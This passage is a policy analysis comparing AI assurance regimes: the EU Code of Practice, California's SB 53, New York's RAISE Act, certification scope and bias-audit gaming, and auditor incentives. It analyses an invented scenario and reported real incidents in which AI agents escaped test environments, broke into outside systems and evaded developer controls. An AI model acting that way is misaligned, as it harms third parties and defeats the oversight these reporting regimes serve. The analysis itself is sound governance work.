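Even without outright contradictions between requirements, the example bank still faces trade-offs. Suppose postcode improves the model's predictions but lowers scores in districts where many immigrants live. The validator concerned with loan losses would want to keep it, while the colleague checking for discrimination would want to drop it. No rule requires the bank to use postcodes, so it can obey both laws by leaving them out and accepting slightly worse predictions, or by finding a better measure of the same risk. It must then record any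 resulting increase in defaults, because its banking supervisor will ask about the model's accuracy.

### What the AI Act adds in each sector

Medical-device law already protects patients by requiring clinical evidence, which an outside body checks for most diagnostic software. MDCG notes, however, that device law doesn't explicitly address risks specific to AI. The AI Act adds explicit requirements on bias, data and automatic logging, and gives the notified body clear powers to examine data sets. It also requires makers to monitor, where relevant, how their device interacts with other AI systems. A good device maker would have dealt with much of this already, but the Act makes it harder for a poor one to report satisfactory average performance while omitting the patients for whom the tool fails.

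A general rule can also do harm if people apply it without medical judgement. The Act requires human oversight, which for most software means that someone can stop the system. MDCG warns that a highly autonomous surgical robot should not let a person intervene at critical moments if that would put the patient at risk. Manufacturers need to analyse the risks of the surgeon's stop button under ISO 14971, as they do for the rest of the robot.

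In banking, the Act adds more, because the model-risk rules were not written to protect loan applicants. A bank can meet every expectation in SS1/23 with a model that makes money and wrongly refuses reliable applicants. Credit and discrimination law give those applicants some protection, but mostly after the refusal, and only if they suspect a problem and complain. The Act requires the bank to look for bias before it uses the model. It also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which the bank identifies who its use of the model could harm and how it will respond. Under the July amendments, the bank can refer to its existing data protection assessment where the two overlap.

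Under the Act, a notified body will examine the stroke tool, even though device law had already defined most of the evidence. The bank will assess its own credit model, even though the questions about applicants are newer to its staff and the results are less visible in its accounts. There is a reasonable case for dropping duplicated requirements one at a time where the older rules protect the same people as the Act, as the Commission may now do for devices. The case is much weaker in banking, because a long validation file may contain nothing about the applicants the model refused.

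## Assurance of the most capable general-purpose models

The CV tool runs on a language model that the tool's maker licenses from another company. If that model is among the most capable, its developer has its own assurance work to do. Most of that work concerns harms far larger than an unfair rejection, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon. The EU, California and New York have all written requirements for these developers. The requirements are broadly similar, but they differ on whether an outsider must test the model and which incidents the developer must report.

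### Why these models have no harmonised standard

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

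CEN and CENELEC have no harmonised standard in progress for these duties because the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. The Commission instead refers providers to its Code of Practice, which it presents as comparable to harmonised standards, according to the European Parliament. The two are not legally equivalent, since the Commission says that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The burden of proof therefore stays with the signatory if the Commission doubts its evaluations.

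The Code does have the advantage of speed. Its drafters finished in less than a year, whereas the first AI Act standard took more than three years from request to citation.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused in July 2025. A company that refuses must still meet the duties in Article 55, but the Code's more detailed terms don't apply to it. For example, the Act requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while signatories have a fixed number of days.

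### Thresholds and starting dates

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the act has applied since January 2026 and an Illinois law will follow in 2027.

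New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeat California's definitions almost word for word. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's financial regulator opened registration on 10 November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team a week later.

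A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations has duties in the EU but not in either state. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations falls under all three regimes, but the two states only require it to publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers, so neither state could fine the start-up under these acts for hiding an incident.

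At the federal level, the US has only guidance. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) writes some of this guidance and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. A January 2025 NIST draft, AI 800-1, advises developers on managing the risk that people will misuse their models.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | NIST and CAISI guidance |
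|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to meet duties in force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Same as California | No legal threshold |
| Gravest risk | Four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons, unsupervised crime or cyberattacks, or a model evading control | Same as California | AI 800-1 concentrates on serious misuse |
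| Evaluations | State-of-the-art tests for each systemic risk before release | Developer describes and follows its own method | Same as California, described "in detail" | Advice on method, without a pass mark |
| Outside testing | Required, with two exceptions | Developer explains how it uses outsiders and how far they took part | Same as California | CAISI tests by agreement |
| Publication | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework and a report for each model, with redactions | Same as California, and the state lists registered developers | Recommended |
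| First incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | No deadline |

The Code has stricter testing requirements than the state laws but looser publication requirements. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their complete framework and model report, but they publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, developers publish the framework itself and must justify any redactions.

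### What counts as an adequate evaluation

The Code requires evaluations to be accurate within the test, a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Testers must also bring out the model's full capabilities, using at least as much skill as the criminals in the risk scenario would have. A model's refusal to help with a cyberattack proves little if an attacker could remove it with a day's extra training. The evaluation team should therefore have access, where appropriate, to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

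The results go into the report to the AI Office, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can then check, for example, whether an answer the developer scored as harmless really is harmless.

Signatories also need qualified independent evaluators from outside the company, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. The second is for a developer that searched early and found no suitable evaluator, but that developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer could misuse it by offering terms that no evaluator would accept.

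In California and New York, developers choose their own tests. They must publish a summary of the results and the extent to which outsiders took part, but they don't have to involve any. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee records that, to meet opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 from California's SB 53 and raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

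CAISI's testing can be more informative than a published description of a testing policy. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent that would have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them. But CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so a developer that expects bad results can decline to be tested.

NIST's documents have some indirect legal effect, because both state laws require large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards. A developer could comply by explaining that it follows CAISI's advice on benchmarks and ignores the rest.

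International promises are looser still. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signers, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, reportedly promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Google and Meta did not sign.

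The Code also provides that the executive who monitors systemic risk should not run research or product development, much as a bank's model validators should not have built the model. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report the Commission published in October, includes a checklist for applying this provision, which suggests that developers found it hard to apply or that the Commission expected them to. The state laws only require developers to describe their internal governance.

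### How far developers set their own limits

All these regimes let developers decide how much risk is too much, though the Code limits their freedom the most. For each of the four named risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The signatory still chooses where each tier begins, but it has to justify its choices, add a safety margin and hold the model back if the risk is not acceptable.

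Suppose two developers each run the same experiment. They ask 100 people without biology training to plan a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Fifty use the model, and 20 of them succeed (40%). The other 50 use only a search engine, and 10 succeed (20%).

The first developer set its limit at a doubling of the success rate, so its model needs stronger safeguards. The second set its limit at half of the novices succeeding with the model's help, so its model passes. Both could comply with SB 53 if they published these limits and followed them. Under the Code, the second developer would also have to allow for weaknesses in its test. If its testers thought better prompting could add ten percentage points, it would have to treat a 40% success rate as reaching the limit.

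The developers' published frameworks differ in this way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage would far exceed California's $1 billion threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in that version, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. The Code requires signatories to set tiers for manipulation, which the two state laws don't mention.

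In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a safety margin. It had not established that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, but it couldn't rule this out.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for not following its published framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines make voluntary promises enforceable, but they also give developers a reason to promise less. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anyone who relies on a developer's promise should therefore check which document contains it.

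A template can make frameworks easier to compare. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published one that marks which parts come from the Code, but a template can't set the limits. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would require the state to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Without that bill, the state's rulemaking power mainly covers reporting and publication, and a weak limit is probably lawful if the developer publishes and follows it.

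### One incident under every deadline

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It sells the model in the EU, California and New York and has signed the Code. Its own staff also use the model as an agent that carries out tasks on computers by itself. At 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, they discover that the agent has broken into a company that runs software for hospitals in Lyon and Buffalo. At 9:00 on Friday, they learn that the break-in caused an outage that delayed a patient's surgery in Buffalo, and that the patient died. The hospital in Lyon still can't use its system.

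| What the developer knows | EU AI Office, under the Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: the agent broke in, and nobody is hurt | Report by Saturday 6 March (5 days) | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Friday: a patient has died | Report by 11 March (10 days from Monday) | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by 20 March (15 days) | Report to the new state office by 9:00 on Monday 8 March (72 hours) |
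| Friday: patients in Lyon are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | Tell a suitable authority, such as the police, by 9:00 on Saturday | Same as California |

The Code requires the developer to report the break-in because it counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, as serious incidents even if nobody is hurt. The two states require a report of a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Both would also require a report of Monday's break-in if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

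The 24-hour rule has the same weakness. It applies only when a "critical safety incident" puts lives in imminent danger, and a loss of control normally counts as such an incident only after it has hurt someone. On Monday, neither act would require the developer to warn anyone, even if it foresaw that hospitals might lose their systems.

The gap is even clearer when a model is stolen. If intruders copied its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, a Code signatory would have five days to report the theft. In California and New York, the developer would have to report it only after it led to death or injury. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a wider definition, which also covers thefts that damage property. California's lawmakers evidently considered the wider definition but used the narrower one for reports to the state.

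The Code's deadlines are also a problem because they run from when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement in the incident, which may be before it learns of the harm. In the example, the developer knew of the model's involvement on Monday but heard of the death only on Friday. If the outage amounted to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer would have two days to report it, and the deadline would pass on Wednesday, before the developer knew of any outage. The Code allows for exceptional circumstances, but a careful developer would report the break-in on Monday and add the rest later.

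The reports also differ in content. The state forms cover the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The first report to the AI Office also covers the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The state laws allow later corrections but set no schedule for them.

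In principle, one federal report could replace the state ones. Each state may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as its own, and a developer could then follow that document instead. In New York, the developer would still have to send the state a copy of the federal report.

The public would see none of these reports. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York exempts them from its public records law, and California does the same. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. States may not see each other's reports either. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that New York's financial regulator could share them through an existing secure platform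 for financial supervision.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The invented break-in resembles two real incidents from the summer of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient and formally requested information on security, external evaluation and monitoring.

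*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked in November for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Complete incident reports under the Code would already have included much of this information, since they cover the harm, the people affected and the developer's response. Perhaps the companies thought the incidents were outside the Code, or reported them in too little detail. Outsiders can't tell, because the reports are confidential.

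*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies at all. One likely difficulty is that an agent can do damage during a developer's own tests, before anyone can buy the model, while much of EU product law applies only once a product is sold. The Code covers development before release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act's scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address this more directly by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and regularly send summaries of those assessments to the state.

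In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it could open formal investigations before the end of the month and that fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. For the invented developer with $2 billion in revenue, that would be $60 million, or 60 times California's maximum for one violation. But a fine that large is of little use if the Commission can't establish what happened. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results and the computing power used.

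### Whether the differences are useful for now

There is a good argument against settling on one set of tests yet. In the laboratory experiment above, the model seemed to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. With only 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points, so the data are compatible with either a trivial effect or an alarming one. A legal limit of, say, 15 points would give a false impression of precision and could go out of date within months as models learn to use new tools. Brookings, a think tank, describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. On that view, regulators can learn from differences between developers' methods if developers publish enough for others to compare them.

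The argument against differing definitions is that a developer can report to the weakest one that applies to it. A developer that has signed the Code must report to the EU's AI Office whatever California requires, so it can't choose one regime and ignore the others. But a developer that hasn't signed could argue that a break-in with no serious harm falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which doesn't list cyberattacks separately. It could then stay silent in California and New York as well, and none of the three governments would hear about the break-in from the developer, even though each has a law on incident reporting.

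Immature testing methods are a much better reason for differences in evaluations than for differences in incident reports. Nobody yet knows how to measure reliably how much a model helps a would-be bioterrorist, so it makes sense to let developers try different methods and show their results. But a developer doesn't need better evaluations to tell a regulator that its agent broke into someone else's computers, so California and New York could add such break-ins, and the theft of model weights, to their lists of reportable incidents now.

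## How firms exploit the differences, and the effect on safety work

Reporting laws define incidents differently, and a developer that uses this as a reason to say nothing about a break-in is avoiding scrutiny. The firm that sells the CV tool could do the same by getting a certificate whose scope leaves the tool out, or by describing the tool so that a law doesn't apply to it. It could also pick a measure or certifier likely to give a good result, or show customers a certificate that proves something other than what they want to know. Much of this is legal, but it usually leaves traces in documents and logs that a reviewer can ask to see.

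### Certificates that leave out the product

Firms set the scope of their own ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so two vendors of hiring tools can both truthfully advertise a certificate, even if their scope statements resemble these invented examples.

| Vendor | Scope of the certificate |
|---|---|
| A | Development, sale and support of the CV tool by the product and data teams in Dublin and Warsaw |
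| B | Use of AI systems by the customer-service department in Dublin |

Vendor B's auditor had no reason to look at the hiring tool. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, recommends that a scope statement describe the AI roles, systems and activities under review, name the departments and locations, and list the factors that influenced the scope. A reviewer can compare each item with the product. If the statement doesn't mention the tool, covers the vendor only as a user of AI, or omits the office where the data team works, the certificate is very weak evidence about the tool.

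Customers should read a company's certificate, not just its press release, before assuming that the certification covers a particular model or service. When Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification, for example, it referred readers to its online Trust Center for the certificate.

Vendors can also present an older certificate as if it covered AI. BSI warns firms that certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, doesn't automatically cover AI governance. It also concedes that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation". BSI sells certification as well as publishing standards, so it has a commercial reason to promise more, which makes its warning credible.

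Firms can also exaggerate what a bias audit shows. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) quote a vendor's claim that its New York bias audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". As far as they could find, the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. The city's law requires results only by sex, race and ethnicity, so a standard audit couldn't have supported the claim for age or disability. A buyer can ask the seller which sentence in the audit report supports such a claim.

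A firm can hold a certificate with the right scope without changing how it works. Management scholars call this "decoupling" and have described it in companies certified to ISO 9001 and to ISO 14001, the environmental standard. There is no comparable body of research yet on ISO/IEC 42001, which dates only from December 2023. A reviewer can look for signs of decoupling in the dates of a firm's records. If the firm completed 40 of its 44 risk reviews in the two weeks before the audit, it probably wasn't using them to make decisions during the year. A reviewer can also ask when a procedure last delayed a release.

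Firms can obtain narrowly scoped or hollow certificates even under a single standard, if it lets them choose what the audit covers and the auditor isn't thorough. Inconsistent rules make the problem worse when a buyer or an authority under another regime accepts the certificate without asking what it covers.

### Describing a tool so that a law doesn't apply

New York City's law covers a hiring tool only if its output dominates the decision in one of the ways the city's rules set out. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC's AI bias audit law* that employers can properly say they are not covered if they ensure human managers play the predominant role.

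An employer that really hands the decision back to its recruiters has legitimately changed its practice. But an employer could also change only its written policy, giving the recruiter's judgement more weight than the score while letting recruiters keep working down the ranking. The difference would be visible in the logs. If 1,000 people apply and the recruiters open only 60 CVs, they can't have formed their own opinion of the other 940. Their agreement with the tool is weaker evidence that the recruiters are following the ranking, because a good recruiter and a good tool would often choose the same people.

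Another sign is that a vendor describes the same tool in two ways. If the vendor promises on its website to cut screening time by 90% but calls the score a minor factor in its compliance memo, a reviewer should ask to see how customers use the tool.

This route depends on differences between laws, since an employer's policy on weighting scores doesn't change the tool's high-risk status in the EU. The EU file may help a reviewer in New York because the vendor has to explain in it what the tool is for and how employers should use it.

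### Choosing a lenient measure

New York City prescribes the impact ratio, which should leave little room for choice. To test this, Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below the four-fifths mark of 0.8, so many unfavourable results were public. But the audits also showed how much the details can change a result.

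The city requires auditors to compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, so an audit that follows the rule cannot contain a ratio above 1. Yet 54% of the audits did.

| Group | Selected | Ratio to the most selected group | Ratio to white applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 40% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| White | 30% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Black | 27% | 0.68 | 0.90 |

Two groups fall below 0.8 in the third column, and none does in the fourth. In the real audits, the cause was generally disagreement about which groups could serve as the comparison, not necessarily an attempt to hide anything. A reviewer who sees any ratio above 1 has reason to recalculate the whole table.

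About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In some audits, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores favour nobody on average, so a good result based on them is no evidence about the tool. Employers can also rely on an audit of pooled data from many companies, which may include few or none of their own applicants. Reviewers should ask how many records came from the employer that posted the audit.

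Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits had such gaps. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio is 0.90. But if another 400 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women the tool rejected, the true rate for women would be 270/1,400, or 19%, and the ratio would be 0.64. When Gerchick and colleagues made a similar worst-case assumption for each group, which they accept is unlikely to hold, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still too high for an audit with many gaps to be reassuring.

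All these choices arise under a single law, so they reflect loose rules and weak checking rather than conflict between regimes. Different regimes also let a firm choose which measure to show each market, such as an impact ratio for American customers and an error rate for European ones, depending on which looks better. If a vendor switches measures between reports, the reviewer should ask for both on the same data.

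### Choosing a lenient certifier

Economists call the search for a sympathetic judge "forum shopping". Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyse it as a three-step game in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*.

1. A seller chooses a certifier. Some certifiers lean towards the seller's interests, and others care more about the quality that users get.
2. The certifier studies the product and decides whether to endorse it. It may also demand changes to the product or its price.
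3. Users decide whether to buy or adopt the product.

A strict certifier is less likely to endorse a product, but its endorsement persuades more users or makes them willing to pay more. Suppose two vendors of hiring tools are weighing this trade-off, and neither knows in advance whether its tool is good. After paying a fixed price, an employer gains €10,000 from a good tool and loses €10,000 on a bad one. The strict certifier approves only good tools, while the lenient one approves all good tools and half the bad ones.

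| | Established vendor | New vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Good tools in every 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Approved by the strict certifier | 60, all good | 30, all good |
| Approved by the lenient certifier | 80, of which 60 are good | 65, of which 30 are good |
| Employer's average result with the lenient certifier's approval | Gain of €5,000 | Loss of about €770 |
| Vendor's best choice | Lenient certifier | Strict certifier |

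Employers will buy from the established vendor if the lenient certifier approves its product, so the vendor chooses that certifier and makes a sale 80% of the time, instead of 60% with the strict one. Employers would expect to lose money if they bought from the new vendor on the same approval, so it has to use the strict certifier, which gives it a 30% chance of a sale.

Lerner and Tirole's general model gives the same result. Owners of more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (2005), a study of such organisations in practice, found, consistent with the model, that those favouring a technology's sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them and tended to attract higher-quality standards. This correlation concerns technical standards and is not evidence about safety.

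Choosing a lenient certifier is therefore not always a sign of a bad product, and Lerner and Tirole even find cases in which partial regulation makes people worse off. But their reassuring results depend on users understanding what an endorsement is worth. If employers in the example mistook the lenient certifier for the strict one, the new vendor would also use the lenient one and sell 65 tools out of 100, 35 of them bad. The example also counts only the employer's gains and losses, while much of the harm from a bad hiring tool falls on applicants, who have no say in the choice.

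The law can also remove the incentive to choose a strict framework. Texas's safe harbour gives the same protection for any recognised risk framework, so a firm that cares only about that protection would choose the cheapest one. This is the clearest way that several sets of requirements could lower standards, but there are no data yet on how firms in Texas choose.

Sellers can also try a strict certifier first and an easier one later. *Fear of Rejection* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) shows that this can benefit the seller when the strict certifier doesn't disclose rejections. EU medical device law makes this harder by requiring manufacturers to tell a notified body about any earlier refusal by another one. A buyer who relies on an ISO certificate can ask the vendor, preferably in writing, whether another certifier has refused it.

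The buyer can also ask whether an accreditation body has checked the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, which according to ISO (2025) covers impartiality and competence. A certifier's record of refusals would be even more informative. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor in New York that gave tools a "pass" on various criteria and had no published audit marked as a failure. This could mean that the auditor was lenient, or that clients who failed didn't post their reports.

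### Missing audits in New York

Clients in New York have good reason not to publish a bad report. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined how employers behaved in the first months of the law. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen applicant might. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

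The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might have put the audit where the students couldn't find it. The study's title is its term for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that answered said that the law didn't apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

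The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found a low ratio in 53% of audits. These findings could be consistent, because a report often contains many ratios. The 386 came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, a report with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of containing at least one low ratio.

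Some employers still appeared to hold back bad results. One had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employees of audit companies told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

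Here the rules themselves conflict. The city requires an employer to publish its impact ratios, and anyone suing the employer for discrimination can use them as evidence. No federal body had promised to protect employers that published. A rough calculation with a hypothetical lawsuit shows the effect on an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.7.

- If posting the audit adds a 10% chance of a lawsuit that costs $5 million, posting costs the employer $500,000 on average.
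- If it doesn't post, the city can fine it up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the employer thinks there is a 5% chance of a full year's fine, the expected cost is about $27,000.

On these figures, the employer saves money by breaking the city's law. It would post the audit only if it thought a full year's fine was more than 91% likely. But if posting didn't add to the risk of a lawsuit, even a 5% chance of a fine would justify posting. The conflict between the two laws and the weak enforcement of the city's law both contribute, and fixing either could be enough to make the employer post the audit.

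New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department hadn't used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's own technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

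The Comptroller's findings concern only enforcement, because the two reviews applied the same rule to the same documents. *Null Compliance* comes closer to showing an effect of inconsistent rules, but it can't separate the effect of fear of lawsuits from the effects of the low chance of a fine and employers' freedom to decide that they aren't covered. The federal retreat from disparate-impact cases in April 2025 might help separate them. If fear of federal agencies kept employers from posting audits, more audits should have appeared afterwards. But private claims remained possible, so the lack of an increase wouldn't rule out fear of lawsuits as a cause.

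### Auditors' pay in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors comes from factories, not AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that are likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator decertify auditors who cheated. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take all the readings.

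Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Half of the plants, chosen at random, came under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the readings and a modest profit.
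- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

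The experiment shows that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change both what they report and what firms do. It isn't evidence about inconsistent rules, because every plant faced the same regulator and the same limits under both systems. Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, and they warn that the results may not hold in other sectors.

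The result is still relevant to AI, because New York employers and firms that want an ISO certificate usually choose and pay their own auditors too. Bias audits would also be fairly easy to check in the same way, by having a second auditor recalculate the impact ratios from the original records for one audit in five. The Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems from the posted audits alone, and someone with access to the records might well find more.

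### The cost of compliance

The other worry about inconsistent requirements is that firms trying to meet them all will have less time and money to make their systems safe. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations, including the AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about the standards for the EU's AI Act. The figures below are companies' expected costs, not their actual spending.

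| Who gave the estimate | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| AI providers, including start-ups with fewer than 20 staff | About €100,000 a year for compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the time of founders or managers |
| A medical technology company | More than €200,000 for certification |
| Legal technology companies | €200,000 to €300,000 a year |

An extra €100,000 would add about 8% to the wage bill of a start-up with 15 employees who cost €80,000 each. That is a lot for a small company, although a company that sells hiring or medical software should probably have somebody working on these problems even without the law. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems, which may gain from strict standards, and sits on the board of the German AI association, whose members may gain from light ones. It therefore isn't clear which way any bias would run.

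The estimates are for the total cost of complying with the AI Act and its standards. The cost of inconsistency is only the part that would disappear if the regimes agreed. If the CV firm spends €100,000 on the AI Act and another €20,000 on turning the same evidence into different documents for New York, Colorado and Texas, inconsistency costs it at most €20,000. Kilian and colleagues don't separate the cost of inconsistency in their figures.

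Some of their interviews concern inconsistency directly. Healthcare companies said that differences between regulatory frameworks were already delaying their entry into the EU and making the United States a more attractive first market. A legal technology start-up found it hard to reconcile the AI Act's logging requirements with lawyers' duty of confidentiality, which varies between EU countries. A financial technology company expected a repeat of the EU's payments directive, which national authorities had interpreted differently.

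In another answer, a manufacturing company said it could easily document how it had developed its system but didn't know which methods of validating the system's performance would be acceptable. The rules in this case were unclear rather than inconsistent. A firm in that position may well put its effort into the documents because it knows they will count.

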